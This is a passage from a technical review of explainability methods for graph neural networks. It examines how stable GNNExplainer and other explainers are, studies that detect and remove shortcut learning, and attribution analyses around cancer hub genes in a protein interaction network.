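Degree was often not the most important feature, although Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected it to be because ER and BA graphs differ mainly in their degree distributions. For GCN on ER graphs, mean neighbour degree and core number scored highest at every depth except two layers. On BA graphs, degree scored no higher than those two features except in a four-layer GCN. Clustering scored low in all the models, as expected, since both kinds of graph have little of it.

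Changing the node vectors to 16 dimensions or starting from a different seed also changed the scores, and only clustering stayed much the same. GIN's scores varied most from graph to graph.

Depth mattered more on the rewired graphs. In the airport data, degree scored higher as depth increased for GCN on 1k graphs, while mean neighbour degree and core number scored lower. For GIN, degree scored high with one layer, but on 1k and 2k graphs its score dropped sharply with more layers. For all three architectures on 1k graphs, degree tended to score low where mean neighbour degree scored high, and vice versa.

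The similarity of the scores across the four real networks surprised Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov most, because they had expected such different networks to need different features. With one layer, for example, GAT's scores on 0k graphs and GCN's on 1k graphs hardly differed between airports, proteins, the web of trust and the Internet.

### Why degree need not come first

The following argument is this report's own. A difference in degree distribution also causes differences in other features, some of which are easier for these models to use.

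| Average over all nodes | ER graph | BA graph |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | about 6 | about 6 |
| Mean neighbour degree | about 7 | about 12 |
| Core number | about 3.7 | 3 |
| Proportion of nodes with fewer than three links | about 6% | close to 0% |

The average degree is the same because the graphs have the same number of nodes and at least approximately the same number of edges. A model that averages over nodes therefore learns almost nothing from the raw degrees. It first has to transform them, for example by giving a positive value only to nodes with fewer than three links. Mean neighbour degree and core number need no transformation because their averages already separate the classes.

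A random edge leads to a node with probability proportional to that node's degree, so when the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, the mean neighbour degree is $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, where the brackets denote averages over nodes. In an ER graph with a mean degree of 6, $\langle k^2\rangle$ is about 42, so the mean neighbour degree is about 7. In a BA graph of this size, hubs raise $\langle k^2\rangle$ to between 70 and 75, so the mean neighbour degree is about 12.

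In a BA graph, each new node makes only three links to older nodes. The newest member of any group therefore has at most three links inside it, so there is no group in which every member has at least four links to other members (a 4-core). Nearly every node has at least three links, so nearly every node has a core number of exactly 3. A large ER graph with an average degree of 6 does contain a 4-core, which by the standard theory of random graphs includes nearly 80 per cent of the nodes.

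"Average core number above 3.3" is therefore a valid rule for predicting the label, and so is "mean neighbour degree above 9". A model that uses either rule can ignore the degree feature, and a low score for degree would then be a correct explanation.

An even simpler rule, using only average degree, might separate the classes. A common way of generating BA graphs gives $3 \times 297 = 891$ edges, whereas an ER graph with three edges per node has 900. If the edge counts consistently differed in this way, that rule would work, just as a single extra edge separates the classes in BA2Motif.

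Message passing also makes the features harder to separate. A layer that averages the neighbours' degrees computes mean neighbour degree, so a high score for the degree feature may reflect a rule about neighbours. Conversely, a GIN layer that adds up the neighbours' core numbers in a BA graph gets three times the node's degree. Masking the degree feature would not remove this information about degree, because it comes from the edges.

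Degree alone is not always enough to distinguish the rewired graphs. A 1k graph and a 2k graph from the same network have the same degrees, so no function of each node's own degree, averaged over the graph, can tell them apart. Summing the neighbours' degrees at each node and then averaging doesn't help either, because a node with degree $k$ contributes $k$ to each of $k$ neighbours, so the total is the sum of $k^2$ in both graphs. The graphs differ in which degrees are next to each other. Mean neighbour degree captures this directly, and a GNN can also extract it by applying a nonlinear function to the neighbours' degrees.

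This makes the similarity across the four networks less surprising. The labels refer to the same three levels of rewiring and the models receive the same four features, so one general rule could work for all four networks. The models may also have started from the same random weights, or the explainer may tend to give certain features high scores whatever the model does. Repeating the comparison with several seeds per network would test the role of the starting weights.

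The one stable result could be due to how GNNExplainer masks features. It masks a feature by scaling it towards zero, and clustering in these ER graphs is already around 0.02, while degrees average 6. Unless the features are first put on a common scale, masking clustering barely changes the input. Masking a nearly constant feature can change the input too much. For example, changing the core numbers of a BA graph from 3 to 0 gives the model values it never saw in training, and the score partly reflects its response to those values.

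### Three causes of variation

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov consider variation with the seed the most troubling result and say it should not occur. They give two possible causes. Training may reach a different solution in which other features matter, or GNNExplainer may settle on a different mask. Only the second is a fault of the explainer, and changing the seed of the whole procedure does not distinguish between the two. Redundant inputs are a further cause, and they can make both of the others worse.

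| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer is noisy | The explainer's seed | The trained model and the graph |
| The trained models differ | The training seed | The graph and the explainer, averaged over many runs |
| Several inputs are interchangeable | The input features | The architecture and the training procedure |

One experiment can cover the first two rows by training several models and explaining each of them several times. For a score $s$ and a trained model $M$,

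$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid M]\big) + \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid M)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between the models' average scores, and the second is the variation between runs on the same model. (With $R$ runs per model, the measured variation between averages still includes $1/R$ of the run-to-run variation.)

Redundant inputs can make an explainer noisy even when the model is fixed. For example, suppose a model's logit is $10m_1 + 10m_2 - 5$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask values of two equally informative features. Like GNNExplainer, the explainer minimises the negative log-probability of the predicted class plus a penalty, here 0.1 for each feature it keeps.

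| Features kept | Negative log-probability | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Either one alone | 0.007 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| Neither | 5.007 | 0 | 5.007 |

The best mask keeps one feature and drops the other, and GNNExplainer's entropy penalty discourages masks that partly keep both. Which feature the mask keeps depends on its random starting values, so two runs can rank the features in opposite orders even though the model uses both equally.

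The edge masks have a related weakness. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) found that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of each edge's gradient and is insensitive to its size. In the paper's graph classification experiments, almost every edge's gradient changed sign at some point between edge weights of 0 and 1. Whether strengthening an edge helps the prediction therefore depends on its current weight, so the mask's initial weights could affect the final explanation.

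### Repeated runs on one model

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) measures the noise from the explainer alone by running it three times on the same trained GCN, with a different seed each time. For each graph, the ten highest-scoring edges from each run are compared by their Jaccard coefficient, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten that share six or seven edges have a coefficient of about 0.5.

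The paper describes GNNExplainer's agreement as around 0.5, but it ranged from 0.18 to 0.80 depending on the dataset. Much of that range is related to graph size, since ten edges make up most of a small molecule but a tenth of a dense social network. The "random choice" column below roughly estimates the agreement between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size. The last column compares the GCN's explanation with those of GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE.

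| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random choice | Same GCN, new explainer seed | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 |

The agreement is well above chance on every dataset, so the explanations are partly reproducible. But explaining the same GCN again changes the result almost as much as switching to another architecture. A researcher who ran GNNExplainer once on a GCN and once on a GIN could easily mistake the explainer's noise for a difference in inductive bias.

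RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose importance survives small changes to the graph, is steadier than GNNExplainer. When Kosan and colleagues reran it on the same GCN, its coefficients on Proteins were 0.85 to 0.91, compared with only 0.37 to 0.42 across architectures. The trained models probably do differ, but GNNExplainer is too noisy to show it.

The edges in the explanations changed between runs, but the quality of the explanations hardly did. Kosan and colleagues infer that one prediction can have several equally good explanations. A stable quality score therefore doesn't show that the explanation itself is stable. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, report that their method's fidelity on MUTAG had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.017 across seeds, but the method may still have selected different subgraphs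 with different seeds.

These results are for small sets of edges and may overstate the noise in the random-graph study. That study averages each score over all the nodes of a graph and compares seeds using averages over many graphs. If the explainer made an independent random choice on each graph, as in the two-feature example, the scores would vary widely between graphs but their average would hardly change between seeds. Differences between the trained models would more easily explain a large shift in the average. The exception would be an explainer that starts from the same random mask on every graph, because its choices would not be independent.

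### Retrained models

In *Learning Mechanically Driven Emergent Behavior with Message Passing Neural Networks*, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) trained GNNs to predict whether an irregular column buckles to the left or the right under compression. They trained ten models from different starting weights and ran GNNExplainer on each, using the same columns. Neither the edges nor the features it marked as important were consistent across the ten models. Prachaseree and Lejeune took this as a sign that each model had learned different geometric features, and doubted that the explanations could reveal which features matter mechanically.

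They do not report running the explainer repeatedly on a single model, so some of the inconsistency could be noise from the explainer. But they have separate evidence that the models differed. Averaging the ten models' predicted probabilities raised accuracy from a mean of 0.934 to 0.952 on the simplest columns and from 0.831 to 0.856 on the most complex, which is possible only if the models make different errors. This check would not work in the random-graph study because all its models are perfectly accurate.

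*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes an experiment that separates the two sources of variation, though it used a recurrent network rather than a GNN. The network made predictions about students on online courses, and the explanations were counterfactual. On four courses, the experiment compared five models trained from different seeds with five explainer runs on one model, using the same 100 students per course. Feature scores varied much more between models than between explainer runs, and on two of the courses they hardly varied between runs. GNNExplainer's results in *GNNX-BENCH* show that other explainers may not follow this pattern.

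Stability can also depend heavily on the combination of dataset and architecture. *GRAFT* (2026) selects the features that matter to a GNN across a whole dataset, and measured how much these selections overlapped across training seeds. The Jaccard coefficient was 0.90 for a GCN on the citation network Cora and 1.00 for a GIN on the Squirrel dataset, but 0.11 for a GAT on the citation network CiteSeer. The selections for different architectures also had little in common. Retraining therefore does not always change an explanation, and researchers have to measure its effect in each case.

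### Testing whether inputs are interchangeable

Redundancy is a property of the data, so repeating the explanation or the training cannot reveal it directly. Kosan and colleagues tested for it by deleting the explanatory edges from every graph and training a new GNN on what remained. The new GNN was often about as accurate as the original, so the remaining data still contained usable evidence in those cases.

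The equivalent test on ER and BA graphs would be to train models on one feature at a time. If core number alone and mean neighbour degree alone both gave perfect accuracy, it would not be surprising if their ranking changed between seeds. Degree tends to score low where mean neighbour degree scores high, which suggests that those two features also substitute for each other.

Training on single features shows which rules are possible, but not which one a given model has learned. One could test this by giving the model trained on all four features ER graphs in which every node's core number is set to 3, as in a BA graph, with the edges and other features unchanged. If the prediction switches to BA, the model depends on core number. If it does not, core number is not decisive on its own. Repeating the test with mean neighbour degree, or with both features at once, would then show whether the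 model relies on one or needs both. Running these tests on models from several seeds would show whether a change in GNNExplainer's ranking reflects a change in the rule.

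## Finding a shortcut with an explainer and then removing it

If an explanation correctly identifies a misleading pattern that a network relies on, training the network not to use that pattern should stop explanations from highlighting it and raise accuracy on graphs where it misleads. Two studies from 2026 change models in this way, though neither reports both effects.

### Cycles that help and cycles that mislead

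*Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies node classification, in which a network labels each node of a large graph. A graph is homophilic if linked nodes tend to have the same label, and heterophilic if they tend to have different ones. A phone network with scammers is heterophilic because scammers mostly call ordinary users. Wang and colleagues measure heterophily by $h_L$, the proportion of edges that join nodes with different labels.

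Wang and colleagues used four synthetic graphs in which motifs such as cycles, grids and houses are attached to a tree or a BA graph. All the nodes in a subgraph have the same features. The original labels follow the structure. In Tree-Cycles, for example, cycle nodes have one label and tree nodes another. They then relabelled nodes step by step so that their labels differed from those of their neighbours, and the accuracy of a GCN fell steeply.

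| Graph | Original $h_L$ | GCN accuracy | Highest $h_L$ | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.06 | 0.991 | 0.50 | 0.532 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.20 | 0.957 | 0.75 | 0.614 |
| BA-Community | 0.26 | 0.842 | 0.85 | 0.501 |

To find out why, they fixed the GCN's weights and applied PGExplainer, the explainer for which Luo and colleagues built BA2Motif. Unlike GNNExplainer, PGExplainer trains one small neural network to score the edges for all predictions. From the node vectors that the GNN has computed, this network produces a number $\omega_{ij}$ for each edge. As *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets out, PGExplainer then draws a random edge weight

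$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\omega_{ij} + \log u - \log(1-u))/\tau\big)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so an edge with $\omega_{ij} = 2$ stays in the graph in about 88 per cent of draws. Training rewards weights that preserve the GNN's original prediction and penalises keeping many edges. Afterwards, the small network can score the edges of new graphs without further training.

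With the original labels, PGExplainer highlighted the cycle around a cycle node that the GCN had labelled correctly. It did the same for grids and houses. In the relabelled Tree-Cycles, it highlighted the cycle around the same node again, but the GCN predicted 0 when the correct label was 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the other nodes in the cycle, most of which have the label 0. They call the highlighted subgraph benign in the original, homophilic graph and malignant in the relabelled, heterophilic one.

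However, a GCN does not receive the neighbours' labels when it makes a prediction. Those labels can affect the prediction only through training, if most nodes in similar positions had the label 0. The GCN also cannot distinguish nodes with identical features and surroundings, so if relabelling gives them different labels, it can at best predict the more common one. Assigning two equally common labels at random would give an $h_L$ of about 0.5, and no network could learn random labels. The GCN may use the cycle, as the explanation indicates, but its errors may come from a lack of usable information.

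The loss curves have the same problem. Training loss fell quickly with the original labels but rose at first with the new ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the GCN had picked up a shortcut. But a shortcut fits the training data, so learning one should lower the training loss. A rising loss is more consistent with labels that can't be predicted from the structure.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical account. They show that one round of message passing multiplies the average class signal in a node's features by

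$$G = \frac{1 + W\big((1+\rho)h - \rho\big)}{d+1}$$

Here $d$ is the node's degree, $h$ is the weighted share of its neighbours with the same label, and $W$ is the total weight of the neighbours, which equals $d$ when all degrees are equal. The average features of the other classes are $-\rho$ times those of the node's own class. With two classes that have opposite features, $\rho = 1$, and a node in a ring has $G = 1$ if both neighbours share its label, 1/3 if one does and −1/3 if neither does, so mixed neighbourhoods weaken the signal. But if the features are the same in every class, as in the synthetic graphs, $\rho = -1$ and $G$ does not depend on $h$. The theorem therefore does not explain the fall in accuracy on those graphs.

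### Separating easy subgraphs from hard ones

To remove the supposed shortcuts, Wang and colleagues built the Causal Disentangled GNN (CD-GNN). Its training has five parts:

1. A soft mask splits the edges and features around each node into a "causal" subgraph and a "shortcut" subgraph, and a separate GNN processes each.
2. The shortcut GNN concentrates on easy nodes. Its loss multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability it already gives to the right label. With $q = 0.5$, the factor is 0.95 for a node at $p = 0.9$ and 0.32 for one at $p = 0.1$.
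3. The causal GNN concentrates on nodes that the shortcut GNN finds hard. Each node's weight is the shortcut GNN's loss divided by the sum of the two GNNs' losses, so losses of 2 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.8.
4. The method shuffles the shortcut vectors and their labels within each training batch. Each GNN must still predict the label that belongs to its own vector, which discourages the causal GNN from using shortcut information.
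5. A further penalty reduces the statistical dependence between the two sets of vectors.

CD-GNN identifies shortcuts by how easy they are to learn, but an easy pattern can also be the right one, like the cycles in the original Tree-Cycles dataset. Wang and colleagues prove that CD-GNN limits the harm from shortcuts. Their proof assumes that the shortcut subgraph captures the harmful motif and that the causal GNN barely depends on it, and an experiment would have to establish both assumptions.

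They compared CD-GNN with a plain GCN and other methods on seven real graphs, averaging three runs.

| Graph | $h_L$ | GCN | Best other method | CD-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.94 | 0.345 | 0.653 | 0.659 |
| Cornell | 0.88 | 0.487 | 0.793 | 0.730 |
| Squirrel | 0.79 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.590 |
| Chameleon | 0.76 | 0.603 | 0.630 | 0.676 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.62 | 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.445 |
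| Computers | 0.23 | 0.648 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Questions | 0.14 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

CD-GNN is a strong classifier, but its gains only partly fit the explanation. In Computers, 77 per cent of edges join nodes with the same label, so recurring subgraphs should mostly help. Yet CD-GNN beat the GCN there by 24 points, almost as much as on Cornell. The second GNN may account for some of this gain, and the GCN's accuracy on Computers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Removing any of the four main loss terms lowered accuracy, but this does not show what the masks had removed.

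Wang and colleagues did not run PGExplainer on CD-GNN or report CD-GNN's accuracy on the synthetic graphs. They also drew the training and test nodes from the same graphs. The experiments therefore do not show that CD-GNN stopped using the subgraphs PGExplainer had highlighted.

### Corrections to explanations

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, avoided some of these problems by planting a known shortcut. Their ER-color dataset has 1,000 random graphs with randomly coloured nodes, and one of two motifs determines each graph's label. Each training graph also contains a purple node if it has one label or a cyan node if it has the other. These nodes have a feature value of 100, compared with 1 for ordinary colours, and are absent from the test graphs. The other dataset, CPatchMNIST, represents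 handwritten digits as graphs of image patches. The colours of two corner patches identify the digit in the training graphs but are random in the test graphs.

Their method, XIGL, is meant for an expert who inspects explanations and marks the nodes that a network should or should not use. No expert took part in the experiments, where the corrections were the known ground-truth masks. The explanations are plain input gradients, with one value $s_j$ for each node $j$. The corrections enter training through a penalty:

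$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for a relevant node and 0 for any other. If one relevant node has a gradient of 1 and the purple node has a gradient of 3, the fraction is 9/10. Halving both gradients leaves it unchanged, so the network has to shift its sensitivity towards the relevant node. *SCL-GNN* (2026) also uses importance scores during training to reduce reliance on spurious correlations, but applies them to feature dimensions.

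The table gives the percentage of test graphs labelled correctly, with standard deviations over five seeds, when every training graph had a correction.

| Network | ER-color, no corrections | ER-color, corrections | CPatchMNIST, no corrections | CPatchMNIST, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
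| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

On ER-color, the corrections raised average accuracy for all four architectures, but the results varied widely between seeds. The GCN's gain of 11 points is about one standard error. Three runs at 90 per cent and two at 50 would produce almost exactly GIN's mean and standard deviation, so the corrections may have worked in some runs and failed completely in others. GIN's 0.2 on CPatchMNIST is puzzling, because a network that read only random colours should still get about 10 per cent right.

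Younesian and colleagues also limited the number of corrections and compared ways of choosing which graphs to correct. Their preferred strategy selects graphs whose gradients are concentrated on a few nodes, on the theory that networks learn shortcuts early and produce confident explanations of them. If explanations show where a network has gone wrong, this strategy should beat random selection. It did in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

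### What a successful correction would show

If penalising a pattern changed both the explanations and the accuracy on shifted graphs, this would support the claim that the original network used the pattern, because we would expect both changes if it did. However, both changes could have other causes, and Younesian and colleagues report only the accuracy.

One is regularisation, since a penalty on gradients can make a network less sensitive in general, which may help on new graphs whatever the mask marks. The version in Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, is more open to this objection because it has no denominator. With two classes, the gradient it penalises is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits, where $p$ is the probability of one class. The network can therefore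 reduce the penalty just by moving its predictions towards 0.5. This factor cancels in XIGL's fraction.

A useful control would compare a penalty on the purple or cyan node alone with a penalty on all the other irrelevant nodes. If only the first improves accuracy, general regularisation is an unlikely cause. This would be more informative than using a random mask of the same size, which would usually penalise the purple or cyan node as well because irrelevant nodes make up most of an ER-color graph.

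The corrections also provide extra supervision by marking where the motif is, which the network might have struggled to find even without a shortcut. To test this, researchers could train networks with and without corrections on graphs that never contained purple or cyan nodes. If the corrections help just as much there, little can be concluded about the shortcut from the gain. The accuracy of the networks trained without corrections would also show how much accuracy there was to recover.

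Finally, an explanation can change while the computation barely does. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is 1 at $x = 100$ and 0 at $x = 0$, but its gradient at 100 is zero. A network could use such a function to detect the purple node's feature value without incurring the penalty. Its gradients would suggest that it had dropped the shortcut, but its accuracy on graphs without purple nodes would not improve. Higher accuracy on shifted graphs therefore shows that more than the explanations changed.

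If the explanations change, researchers also need to check how much they would have changed without the penalty, by training for the same time without it from several seeds and rerunning an explainer that played no part in the training. PGExplainer is a reasonable candidate, since *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) cites an earlier finding that its explanations were 35 per cent less unstable than the average for other explainers. However, the 2024 paper also chose PGExplainer as a target for attack. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the pattern would be a more direct check.

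### Explanation quality and accuracy on shifted graphs

Retraining can also test whether an explanation identifies useful information. Kosan and colleagues trained new networks after deleting the explanatory edges, whereas *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the highest-scoring edges and fine-tunes the original network before measuring its accuracy. Without fine-tuning, accuracy might fall only because the altered graphs differ from those the network was trained on. If several edges carry the same information, accuracy may hold steady until the last of them is removed and then drop suddenly. Fine-tuning also lets the network learn a new rule, so steady accuracy does not prove that the original network did not use the removed edges.

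Zhang and colleagues instead use explanations to guide the training of new networks by penalising gradients at nodes outside the explanation. Their Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage gain in accuracy on shifted graphs over an unguided network. They trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, splitting each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight. Each network was trained on one part and tested on the other three.

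With ground-truth masks, the scores for GAT were positive in all 32 combinations in the main table, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. However, each score is the largest gain over the three test parts. If guidance had no effect and the three comparisons were independent, the largest gain would still be positive seven times in eight. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence that guidance helps, although 32 positive scores are harder to attribute to chance.

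Masks from eight explainers helped less than the ground truth. On the mutagenicity dataset, most of them still helped, but one explainer's masks lowered accuracy under two of the shifts. On the triangle dataset, many scores were exactly zero because the procedure had reduced those explanations to a three-node path, which matched almost every part of the graph and left no nodes to penalise.

A faithful explanation can receive a low score. If a network has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight it and may lead the new network to make the same mistake. The score therefore measures whether explanations identify subgraphs that remain useful under a shift, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

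*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in self-explaining GNNs and similar designs, in which a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier makes a prediction from it. Even when the detector finds the right subgraph, information from the rest of the graph can still leak into the classifier. Across three architectures and three synthetic benchmarks, networks with higher combined plausibility and faithfulness tended to have a smaller performance gap between training-like and shifted graphs. The correlation was −0.83 for the gap in the probability given to the right label and −0.74 for the gap in accuracy. These correlations come from only nine combinations of architecture and benchmark, and a small gap does not imply high accuracy, since a network that always guesses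 has no gap.

Azzolin and colleagues also changed the architectures directly, for example by restricting the final pooling to the selected subgraph. On a dataset of coloured digits, this raised the faithfulness of a network called LECI from 48 to 58 per cent and its accuracy on shifted graphs from 26 to 58 per cent. The same change to another network, GSAT, raised faithfulness on a motif dataset from 58 to 60 per cent but lowered accuracy from 75 to 59 per cent. Azzolin and colleagues attribute such losses to the detector, because a classifier that depends more strictly on the selected subgraph will make more mistakes if the detector selects the wrong one.

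## Gene networks and protein–ligand complexes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could check an explanation against a motif, degree threshold or shortcut they already knew about. Nobody has a complete rule for telling a tumour from healthy tissue by its gene activity, or for predicting how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. An explanation could be more valuable for these problems because it might reveal part of the rule, but it is also harder to check.

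### Attribution around four cancer genes

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN to distinguish breast tumours from the healthy tissue beside them. They used 1,109 tumour samples and 113 healthy ones from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of cancer data. All samples share one graph, whose nodes are genes and whose edges are the 100,000 most reliable physical interactions in STRING, a database of links between proteins. The samples differ only in the measured activity of each gene, which is the node's single feature.

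The network has three layers that add up the neighbours' vectors, followed by mean pooling. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 89.7 per cent on validation data. Higgins and colleagues applied four explainers to the trained network: integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Saliency is the plain gradient of the output with respect to the input. LRP passes the output back layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions.

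They concentrated on TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four well-known cancer genes that are also hubs. For each hub, they sorted the other genes into shells by their distance from it and averaged the absolute scores in each shell. Integrated gradients gave these averages:

| Distance from the hub | TP53 | BRCA1 | ESR1 | MYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 link | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
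| 2 links | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 3 links | 0.00061 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.00067 |
| 4 links | 0.00028 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 | 0.00014 |

Higgins and colleagues compare this profile to the eye of a storm and infer that the disease signal lies more in the neighbourhoods of hubs than in the hubs. LRP gave a flatter version of the profile, although its peak around BRCA1 was two links away. Saliency sometimes scored the hub highest. GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance from the hub, and around BRCA1 they went from 0.0046 at one link to 0.0657 at four.

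The zeros at the centre are suspicious and could be an artefact of missing data. Integrated gradients (with the usual baseline of zero) and LRP both multiply by a gene's activity, so they give zero to any gene whose recorded activity is zero. GNNExplainer, which also gave BRCA1 a zero, has nothing to mask in such a gene. Saliency doesn't multiply by the activity, and it gave ESR1 and TP53 high scores. This combination would result if, for example, the hubs' identifiers did not match between the two databases and the software filled the gaps with zeros. Checking the four genes' input values would settle the matter.

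Higgins and colleagues also found a trade-off between the explainers. The enrichment ratio in the next table is the average score in a hub's neighbourhood (the hub and everything one link away) divided by the average outside it. For the AUROC, the relevant genes are those in the neighbourhood.

| Explainer | Enrichment ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
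| Saliency | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

They describe integrated gradients as good at localising the signal and saliency as better at ranking genes overall. But an AUROC of 0.26 is far below chance. Most of MYC's neighbours scored lower than a typical gene elsewhere, and the high average comes from a few genes with very large scores. Of the 2,024 genes in MYC's neighbourhood, 24 were among the 50 highest-scoring genes overall, compared with about five expected by chance. These genes may well be interesting, but they are poor evidence about the neighbourhood as a whole.

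### Why well-connected genes stand out

An explainer would probably highlight hub genes even if the neural network had learned nothing specific about them. Researchers have studied genes such as TP53 far more than most others, and proteins that are studied more tend to have more recorded interactions. A gene's reputation in cancer research and its degree in STRING therefore both depend on how much it has been studied, so an explainer that favoured high degree would seem to rediscover famous cancer genes.

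Message passing adds to the problem, because well-connected nodes and their neighbours have more ways to affect the output. In a simplified network with all weights equal to 1 and no activation function, a gene linked only to a hub with 2,000 links has 2,000 two-step routes through the graph, while a gene linked only to a gene with five links has five. Gradients would be large next to any hub and small in remote parts of the graph, whether or not the hub was related to cancer.

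To find further candidate genes, Higgins and colleagues turned the storm profile into a score for every gene:

$$\text{hub score} = \frac{\text{mean}(1\text{ link}) + \text{mean}(2\text{ links})}{2\cdot\text{mean}(3\text{ or more links})}$$

They computed it for each explainer and for a consensus, a weighted average of the percentile ranks of the explainers' values. Integrated gradients and saliency have a weight of 1, and LRP has 0.5. A search for better weights gave 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for saliency and 0 for the others. The table shows how the four cancer genes ranked among roughly 11,000.

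| Gene | Integrated gradients | Consensus | Tuned consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

These ranks are not an independent test, because the profiles of the same four genes suggested the formula, and Higgins and colleagues judged the tuning by how highly these genes ranked.

They did examine the role of degree. A straight-line fit on the logarithm of degree explained 19.6 per cent of the variance in hub scores from integrated gradients but only 2.3 per cent for either consensus. They conclude that the consensus greatly reduced the bias, but their rank correlations contradict this. The Spearman correlation between degree and hub score was 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.69 for the consensus and 0.79 for the tuned consensus.

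Extreme scores can explain why these figures seem to conflict. Suppose 100 genes have evenly spaced log-degrees and, in order of degree, the first 99 score 1 to 99 and the last scores a million. The ranking follows degree perfectly, but a straight line fitted to the scores against log-degree explains only about 3 per cent of the variance. The consensus scores do include extreme values, such as 983 for TP53, while the other three genes score between 28 and 59. The score is meant to rank genes, so the rank correlation is the more relevant measure, and by that measure the dependence on degree either hardly changed or grew.

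Higgins and colleagues' correction is weak for the same reason. They subtracted the fitted line from each score and ranked the genes again. TP53 stayed fifth, but the line accounts for only about 20 of those 983 points for a gene with about 2,000 links. MYC fell from 151st to 869th in the untuned consensus, and from 54th to 58th in the tuned one.

### Rewiring the gene network

A stronger control would change which genes interact while keeping every gene's degree the same. We could pick two edges at random, say from a to b and from c to d, and replace them with edges from a to d and from c to b, unless one of these already exists or would join a gene to itself. After many swaps, TP53 has as many links as before, but to different genes. These swaps produce the 1k level of the dk-random graphs in the random-graph experiments.

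The experimenter would then train new networks on, say, 50 rewired graphs with the original activity data, and compute the hub scores for each. Retraining is important because a network trained on the real graph might behave erratically on a rewired one. If TP53 also ranked near the top on most of the rewired graphs, its degree and the activity data would be enough to explain its rank. If it ranked near the top only on the real graph, its rank would depend on its actual interaction partners. If accuracy did not fall on the rewired graphs, the network would not need the real interactions to recognise tumours.

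Higgins and colleagues did not run this control. They call for degree-matched controls, which would compare TP53 with other genes of similar degree, and for checks on how much the results depend on the model.

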